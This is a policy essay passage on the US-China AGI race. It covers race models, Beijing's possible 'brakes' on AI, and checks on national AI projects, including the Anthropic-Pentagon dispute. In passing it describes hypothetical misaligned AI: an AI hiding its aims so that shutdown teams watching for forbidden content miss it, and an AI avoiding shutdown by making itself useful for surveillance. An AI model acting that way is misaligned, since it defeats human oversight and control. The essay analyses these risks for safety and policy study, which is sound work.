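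There is plenty of evidence of enmity on both sides. Transformer quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. In the model's terms, this is an enmity of 1 or more. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu wrote that other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This is how a player in a race reasons, although Liu was writing about losing his own career to AI and said nothing about lowering safety standards.

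It is less certain that safety precautions slow developers much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that is right, a developer gains very little by cutting corners, and even a small lead leaves time for full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also find that risk falls as skill becomes more important than risk-taking. But the estimate is for modest regulation, and the trade-off is much harsher if making AGI safe requires developers to pause for months.

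### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered what happens when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. For two teams, this is x/(1 + e). Weak teams take the most risk because they can win only by neglecting safety.

Enmity still makes everyone less safe, but the effect is smaller. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cuts a given team's safety by a quarter, whereas it can halve the leader's safety when both teams know the gap between their capabilities. In a third version of the model, the teams don't even know their own capabilities.

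The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Cutting corners matters more than capability when μ is 0.5, and less when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | μ = 0.5, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 78% | 33% | 19% |
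| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about capability, because they lack the reason to take risks that comes from knowing a race is close. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous condition, except when both μ and enmity are low. In the second column, teams that know only their own capability run a higher risk than teams that know everyone's.

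American and Chinese developers are closer to the bottom row than the top, because they test each other's models and many of the Chinese ones are open to download. Secrecy might slow the race a little, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### When restraint is stable

The Oxford model assumes that a race is already under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines when two countries would choose to race. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or faster, with less effort to reduce risk. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and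 war.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. When the gain is larger than the loss, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. When the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

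Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.2 and c is 2. Accelerating alone gains 1.8 and costs 2, so neither country wants to accelerate first. Both can expect 7 if they hold back and 5 if they race. Now suppose the only change is that each country comes to believe second place is worth just 1, so coming first matters more to it. The gain from accelerating alone rises to 2.7, both countries accelerate, and each can expect 3.5, compared with 5.5 if both had held back.

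Even when the harm, c, is large, a country in this model always accelerates if it expects its rival to. The model assumes that the rival's acceleration alone does the full harm c to the world, so the country loses nothing more by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, each country has some reason to be careful whatever the other does.

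Tegmark's own proposal needs something like that. He would have each country allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and hold back AGI until its makers could prove it safe, as regulators do with untested drugs. He expected the United States and China to do this out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. But the comparison with drugs is weakest for the most dangerous systems, because an unsafe drug mostly harms people in the country that allows it, while an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone. American restraint would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident. One reader replied to Tegmark that the way to win was to reach an agreement, which is different from refusing to compete.

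Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which the countries keep choosing whether to accelerate until AGI arrives. Both earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime, and if either accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating for good. This threat can keep both from accelerating when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and the countries earn more from holding back together than from racing together. An agreement would become harder to keep as AGI got closer, because less time would be left to punish a country that cheated, and the choice would become more like the one-off game.

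Punishment works only if each country can tell what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues recommend ways of verifying restraint. This is consistent with the Oxford finding that information is dangerous, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but evidence that the rival is keeping to an agreed limit removes one. In practice the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, since an inspector who checked a laboratory's safety work would probably also learn a good deal about its capabilities.

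In the RAND model, both countries have the same view of the risks, which is doubtful. It is unclear whether either government accepts that c is large. The Chinese newspaper article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

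### How much time a lead buys

Supporters of an American lead can accept the Oxford model and draw a different lesson. In the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), so a larger lead makes the world safer, just as less enmity does. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that democracies had to be ahead partly because there would otherwise be a "racing dynamic". He also said that people who feared China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down were "absolutely correct".

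Amodei's September proposal for slowing down follows from this. As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Stan reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These measures would lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

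By this rule, a lead of about three months allows about three months of delay in total. In the same essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The rule therefore allows at most a quarter of the time he would like. To get the rest, the United States would have to lengthen its lead a great deal or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants to try both.

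Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would delay American progress by less than 90 days, because developers could do other work in the meantime. A full 90-day delay would use up nearly the whole American lead, and the next generation of models would need another wait.

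The rule may be too strict, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. *America First* suggests that slower public releases might be enough to preserve the lead, but calls this speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Slower releases would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI improving itself inside the laboratories.

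In another way, the rule is too generous. In the Oxford model, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the runner-up to an American company may well be another American company. Karpf blames the present danger on a handful of companies racing for customers and investors' money, and that race would continue even if China dropped out. A three-month national lead gives Anthropic or OpenAI three months for safety only if the American companies slow down together. Amodei's plan includes such coordination, but he says some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support.

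Bauschard raises the different problem of how to measure the lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots and uses AI in more factories. The lead's importance depends on whether one country can do something to the other that the other cannot counter, and a gap in months on a general index does not show that. A government following Amodei's rule could slow down too much or too little because it had measured the wrong thing.

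Attempts to lengthen the lead may also increase enmity. If export controls doubled the American lead but also doubled Beijing's fear of losing, Δ/e would stay the same and nobody would be safer. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering". Such statements are easy to make, though, and don't show how much faster or less safely Chinese laboratories now work. We can only guess how the controls affect enmity, although their effect on China's supply of chips is visible.

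Bauschard also cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. An American lead long enough to make the technology safe might therefore provoke a war.

### What follows winning

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern lists what the United States could do with a lead of a year or so. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also share the technology with the CCP, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and expects leaders to choose something easier that puts off the problem. China would then get AGI too, and the world would look much as it would have if both countries had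 built it at the same time.

Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project. Its leaders set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, but once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project, they continued without asking what an American bomb would lead to. The American bomb made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want their own. The mathematician John von Neumann had a plan to keep the monopoly by bombing Moscow at once, but there was never any chance that the United States would do it.

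Advocates of an American lead have since offered answers. Aschenbrenner proposes a deal in which China accepts limits in return for a share of the benefits, and Amodei proposes containing autocracies from a position of strength. Both plans require the United States to be well ahead when the bargaining starts. But Amodei also wants to use the lead to slow down, and China catches up by a month for every month that American companies wait for safety research. If they slow down by the full length of the lead, as his rule allows, the United States has no lead left to bargain with. Doing both would require a much longer lead than today's.

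Amodei warns that rapid self-improvement could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The same process could turn even a short lead into a decisive advantage, which seems to favor racing, but the leader would have to rely on its newest systems before it had time to check them. It would therefore be least likely to keep control when being first was most valuable.

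## The case that a Chinese sponsor might be no worse, or better in some respects

If the main danger is losing control of an AI, it matters which government would act sooner to stop it. A June 2026 essay on LessWrong argued that this might be the Chinese government, because the CCP is so intent on keeping power that it would see an AI outside its control as a rival and shut it down early. The essay was written by a citizen of an American ally who had taken it for granted that China must not win and ended up ambivalent.

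The argument accepts most of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say about the Chinese Communist Party. If humans keep control of AI, an outcome shaped by the party may well be worth less than one shaped by the United States, but the party's fear of rivals could make it more likely that humans keep control.

### The party's brakes

The essay took this idea from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the Chinese elite. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih described a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the party's seven-member top committee and is the official responsible for science and cybersecurity. Shih said Ding had argued that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih concluded that for the Chinese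 government "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI itself". He said that all but one or two companies in the United States simply try to reach AGI as soon as possible.

Shih expected the party to choose people in every government agency and company that uses AI who could slow or stop it. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had someone who could shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He inferred this from how China runs the internet and offered no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

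The argument is strongest when it considers the party's power as well as its motive. An American president who wanted to halt a leading lab might have to fight the company in court, and would have to halt its American competitors too. The CCP could order every Chinese lab to stop on the same day. It has also accepted large economic losses to get its way, as when the central government, in Shih's words, "basically killed the land market in 2022". The LessWrong essay draws a contrast with *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the American government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned AI.

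But Shih was mostly talking about a different danger. He said the party feared that someone abroad, or even inside the party, would use AI to take its power. When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut the service down, Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it. He also mentioned AGI "taking off" and undermining the party's authority, and the team could shut the service down for that reason too. But the team would be watching for forbidden content, and an AI that was hiding its aims would have no reason to produce any.

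Shih expected China to pour money into AI and help DeepSeek find chips, and he thought beating the United States was very important to Xi Jinping personally.

### Beijing's own case

Chinese leaders talk publicly about the need to control AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

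Beijing has also proposed a global body for cooperation on AI. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a broadly agreed framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members.

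This case is addressed to the four in five people who are neither American nor Chinese. Washington's slogan is "We intend to win it", while Beijing offers other countries a seat in a new organisation and says the United Nations should be the main channel for making rules. Someone in Jakarta might reasonably find Beijing's offer more attractive, especially after comparing the two countries' records of military intervention.

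China's published plan is less cautious than the speeches. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), whose tenth point is about safety. It recommends risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, testing, emergency response, and research to make AI easier to interpret. Most of the other points are about building and using AI faster, and the second encourages "bold experimentation". Xi himself compared AI to a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability". The plan mentions neither AGI nor a pause. It also lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, which would give China a reason to refuse foreign inspectors.

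A country that is behind also gives up little by talking about restraint. In a discussion that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Another, who had lived in China for almost a decade, called China's statements "a case of sour grapes" and predicted that a China close to AGI would promise to lead the world into a prosperous future with it. Chinese labs have since come within months of the frontier, and Xi still talks about human control. That counts a little against the prediction, but only a decision that required China to give something up would be good evidence, and the LessWrong essay proposes two such decisions.

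### The chips that China would not buy

Nvidia's H200 is an older chip that is still better for training AI than anything made in China. The United States used to ban its export to China, but the Trump administration began to allow sales to approved customers after trade negotiations. Beijing restricted purchases, though a country that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably have bought all it could.

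It has relaxed a little since. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported in July that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August, but companies must keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, where they can presumably still use it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

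The essay is right that Beijing's refusal meant accepting slower AI for the sake of something else. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, so Chinese companies clearly wanted far more of these chips than they could get.

Beijing appears to want independence from American suppliers. If Chinese companies could buy every Nvidia chip they wanted, Huawei would lose customers and China would remain exposed to the next American ban. Analysts told Feng that the partial easing was meant to relieve a bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. If this is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now so that it can move faster later, as a country would if it expected a long race and meant to win it.

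The details of the policy fit this explanation better than they fit fear of AI. AsiaOne cites a report that officials would allow H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running existing models). A government worried about losing control would have more reason to restrict training, because most new capabilities come from it. Beijing also doesn't seem to object to computing power as such. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

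### The court rulings on AI and jobs

The essay's other evidence is that Chinese authorities have publicised rulings against companies that replaced workers with AI. In Hangzhou, a technology company dismissed a worker, identified only as Zhou, with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) explains that the case depended on whether replacement by AI is a "major change in the objective circumstances", which Chinese law accepts as a ground for ending a contract. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, and two courts ruled against the company.

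A Guangzhou court reached the same conclusion about a graphic designer who had received 41,000 yuan in severance. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that in December 2025 a Beijing city bureau named ten typical labour disputes of the year, including the dismissal of a map-data collector whose work had gone to AI.

A company that has to keep paying a worker saves less by buying AI to do the same job. The essay therefore calls the rulings "a functional brake on revenue" for Chinese AI companies, which are already short of money. It cites private AI investment in 2025 of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the essay's highest figure for Chinese government funding, $56 billion, China's total would be less than a quarter of private American investment alone.

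The Hangzhou ruling restricts AI layoffs less than some headlines suggest, such as Swezey's (2026) *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, which sounds like a general ban. The court's published reasoning, quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), was that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty, and that nothing had made it impossible to continue the contract. An employer can still bring in AI, but cannot use that alone as an excuse to break a contract cheaply. According to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Chinese companies are adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones, with encouragement from the country's top leaders.

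The party has an obvious reason to reassure workers, since large numbers of people who had lost their jobs to machines might protest. People Matters' *China court rules AI adoption alone cannot justify employee dismissal* points out that the Hangzhou court published its decisions just before International Workers' Day. This explanation partly supports the essay, since it is another case of the party putting its own security ahead of faster AI. But unrest is a familiar threat that the party already has ways to handle. The rulings affect how quickly offices use AI and don't require any lab to hold back a more powerful model.

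One would also expect a government that thought AGI was decades away to build up its own chip industry and protect jobs, because it would see little to gain from hurrying. The essay acknowledges this possibility for the chip policy. If China's leaders do think AGI is that distant, their present patience is very weak evidence of what they would do once they believed it was close. They might slow down, or they might rush because they thought they had one chance to overtake the United States.

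### Whether bad news would reach the top

Leaders can stop a dangerous AI only if someone tells them about the danger. An engineer who reports that the company's best model is deceiving its developers may ruin a project that powerful people want to succeed. The LessWrong essay raises this problem as an objection to its own argument, citing Chernobyl.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Officials in Moscow heard within hours and had a commission on site that evening, although the plant's managers had understated the radiation. The authorities did not tell people in the neighbouring town of Pripyat to leave until the next afternoon. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

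An earlier failure to share information did more harm. Reactor designers had learned by 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The Chernobyl operators who pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, seem not to have known this, and pressing it helped cause the explosion.

The early weeks of COVID-19 are a closer precedent, because they involve the CCP and a system that China built to prevent concealment. After officials hid the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China gave hospitals a way to report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials instead of using it. The national disease-control agency learned of the outbreak only when someone leaked local notices online. A few days later, the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues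 in a private chat.

So the official channel failed, and an unauthorised leak conveyed the warning instead. By 14 January China's health minister was privately telling provincial officials that the situation was grave, but the government did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The party can allow officials to report problems upward while punishing people who warn the public. Reporting upward might be enough for shutting down a rogue AI, but a country that punishes public warnings loses its backup for when the official channel fails.

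A backup route for warnings can matter a lot. Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels of officials. If each level passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the top in 59% of cases. If fear lowers that rate to 70% at each level, only 17% of warnings reach the top. Adding an independent public route that works half the time would raise the share to 58%.

Other cases make the contrast between the two systems less sharp. When a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, appeared in 2013, China told the World Health Organization within days of identifying it. The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart three months before Chernobyl. Engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold weather could make its seals fail, but their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute. The American advantage was clearest afterwards,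 when a public inquiry exposed the fault within months, whereas Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's operators for years. Finding and fixing faults this way is very valuable, but only if the first accident is survivable.

Shih is less pessimistic about information reaching China's leaders than these precedents might suggest. He said expertise could reach them through many channels, and that professors who lecture to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, face unscripted questions. The people he expects to be able to slow or stop AI development might also have better incentives than Wuhan's health officials did. An official whose job is to find political threats in a company gains by reporting one, while a manager responsible for the company's success has a reason to hide it.

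But Shih also said that although senior officials could once argue with the party leader, nobody would dare to now, and officials who stall risk a purge. If Xi had decided that a particular AI was essential for beating the United States, a correct warning might reach his office and still have no effect.

### From motive to ability

Stopping a dangerous AI takes more than a motive to keep control. Someone has to notice the danger, the warning has to reach a person with authority, that person has to decide to stop the AI, and the order has to work in time. The party's fear of rivals mainly makes the third step more likely. Suppose Chinese leaders would always stop a dangerous AI once warned and American leaders would do so half the time, but a warning reaches the top 40% of the time in China and 80% in the United States. If each country has a 50% chance of noticing the danger and a 50% chance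 that the order works, both have a 10% chance of stopping the AI. If the AI hides its aims well enough that the chance of noticing falls to 10%, the chance of stopping it falls to 2% in both countries.

Noticing the danger depends on technical work, including how thoroughly labs test their models. Scientists also need enough independence to tell the leadership that an AI it favours is unsafe, and the party might resist giving them that. Shih blamed many of the party's policy failures, including the excesses of Zero-COVID, on its habit of rejecting anything that would reduce its power, such as letting scientists become more independent.

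The order to stop might fail as well. A team at DeepSeek could switch off the company's own service, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded. Chinese policy makes this problem worse by promoting open source. Xi encouraged it in his speech, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists promoting it among the measures in a new national action plan. The LessWrong essay concedes that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI.

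The party's motive for shutting down an AI that looked disloyal could also lead it to keep a dangerous one that was excellent at finding dissidents and predicting plots. An AI trying to avoid being switched off could make itself useful in this way. American leaders might also be tempted to keep a dangerous AI if it won wars or elections for them, but the temptation is greater for rulers who could lose everything if they lost power.

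If the brakes did work, the CCP would have a controllable AI, and Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's fears about permanent rule would fully apply. The worse that future is, the better the Chinese brakes would have to be to make a Chinese sponsor preferable. Someone who values it at 0.1 of an American-led one would prefer a Chinese sponsor only if China's chance of keeping control were more than ten times the American chance, which is possible only if the American chance is below 10%.

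## Who could stop the people running a national AGI project

Some checks restrain the company building an AGI and others restrain the government sponsoring it. A country can have strong checks on one and weak checks on the other. For example, if the CCP could shut down any Chinese AI it distrusted, that would protect China from a reckless company but would not restrain the CCP itself.

| Check | United States | China |
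|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Congress can withhold money, subpoena witnesses or ban a project by law | The National People's Congress has similar powers on paper, but its full session has never voted down a bill |
| Courts | Judges can block government action under the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act | Companies can sue agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law, but not over acts of state such as national defence |
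| Elections | Voters choose the House of Representatives every two years and the president every four | Voters directly elect only the lowest local congresses |
| Press | The First Amendment protects most publication | The party controls the news media |
| Whistleblowers | A California law protects AI company staff who report catastrophic risks | The State Secrets Law punishes leaks |
| Boards and staff | Directors can halt a release, and staff can resign | The party's constitution requires a party branch in any firm with three or more members |
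| Regulators | The Commerce Department controls exports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive practices | The Cyberspace Administration registers public AI services and can suspend them |
| Rival factions | States, the opposition party and competing firms can sue, legislate or campaign | The party's Central Committee could in theory remove the leader |

### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

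The best test so far of the American checks began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for defence work forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

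The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

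Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording but said its contract still limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

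Hegseth had invoked two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures less than three weeks after the company sued. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The government had offered only a four-page memorandum to justify them.

The appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law covers anyone who might restrict how a product works, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic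 would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or be officially labelled a security threat.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

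So far, only one of the two labels remains in force. Meanwhile, the department has been changing suppliers and had completed about two-thirds of the move by June, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. No court prevented this, and even the order that Lin (2026) issued in March left the department free to use other AI companies. Neither lawsuit was about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. The courts gave Anthropic's right to criticise some protection, but the limits the company had wanted applied only to its own product.

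Those limits were weak even while they lasted. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see directly how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

The department can also argue on democratic grounds that voters elected the president, not Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic, however, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Until Congress updates the law, a right to all lawful uses includes any that Congress did not foresee and forbid.

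A Chinese company would have found it far harder to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have sued the government over military use of its models, though some may bargain in private. Anthropic, by contrast, refused in public, stayed in business, and got a federal judge to call the government's measures "illegal and baseless". The American government still largely got what it wanted, a military supplier that accepted its terms.

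### What the regulators can halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to the trade publication TechTarget, it invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order imposes no licensing, and that Trump had put off signing a broader version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry.

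Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

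Washington took one company's best models off the market in an evening, without a new law or a court hearing. This weakens the argument that only Beijing could stop a leading lab quickly. But Washington has not tried to stop several labs at once, or to stop one from training a model the lab does not plan to sell.

The FTC works more slowly. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. The FTC could establish that a company had misled its users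 about safety, but it has no power to license model training.

It is also a poor check on the president, who removed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. But OpenAI is also under investigation, and a regulator would have good reasons to look into both companies' safety incidents. An outsider cannot easily tell proper oversight from punishment when the president has both attacked Anthropic and chosen the regulators.

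China's rules look stricter for AI services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. By March 2025 the agency had registered 346 services. The measures exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so a lab could train an AGI and use it internally without having to register it.

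Beijing has other ways to deal with a company it distrusts. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial firm Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Regulators fined Ant's sister company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 and the ride-hailing firm Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022. By February 2025 Ma was back in favour and attending a meeting with Xi. Companies that move abroad are still within Beijing's reach. In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

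Beijing's record of restraining companies is at least as strong as Washington's. But none of the Chinese companies got a court to examine whether the government's motives were lawful, as Anthropic did.

### Checks inside the companies

American boards have some formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. It is less clear whether directors would use such a power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

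Staff have power because they are hard to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Neither document could stop a project, but the same people might be able to stop one by threatening to resign. That threat will weaken as AI does more of the labs' research.

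Whistleblowers have had legal protection in California since January 2026, when the law in the table took effect. The law's future is uncertain. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions a federal order of December 2025 that seeks to counter state regulation of AI.

In a private Chinese firm, the party branch usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but it gives the party a channel into the company. The party can also instruct people directly. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A party branch might well pass on a warning about a dangerous model, but it could hardly object if the party itself wanted to misuse one.

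### Lawmakers, reporters, voters and rivals

Congress has stopped one important AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the White House had supported the ban. Five months later Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order. The National People's Congress has been less of an obstacle to China's leaders. Its standing committee added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, while the government left a proposed general AI law out of its legislative plan for that year.

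American reporters, using unnamed sources, revealed the dispute over Claude weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. They have had less access to the Pentagon since October 2025, when most large news organisations handed in their passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting. Reporters in China face much greater risks. In September 2025 a court there sentenced Zhang Zhan, who had already been to prison for her reports from Wuhan during the COVID-19 outbreak, to another four years. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th out of 180 countries for press freedom that year and China 178th.

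Elections are the check that China most clearly lacks, but AI companies have money to spend on American elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

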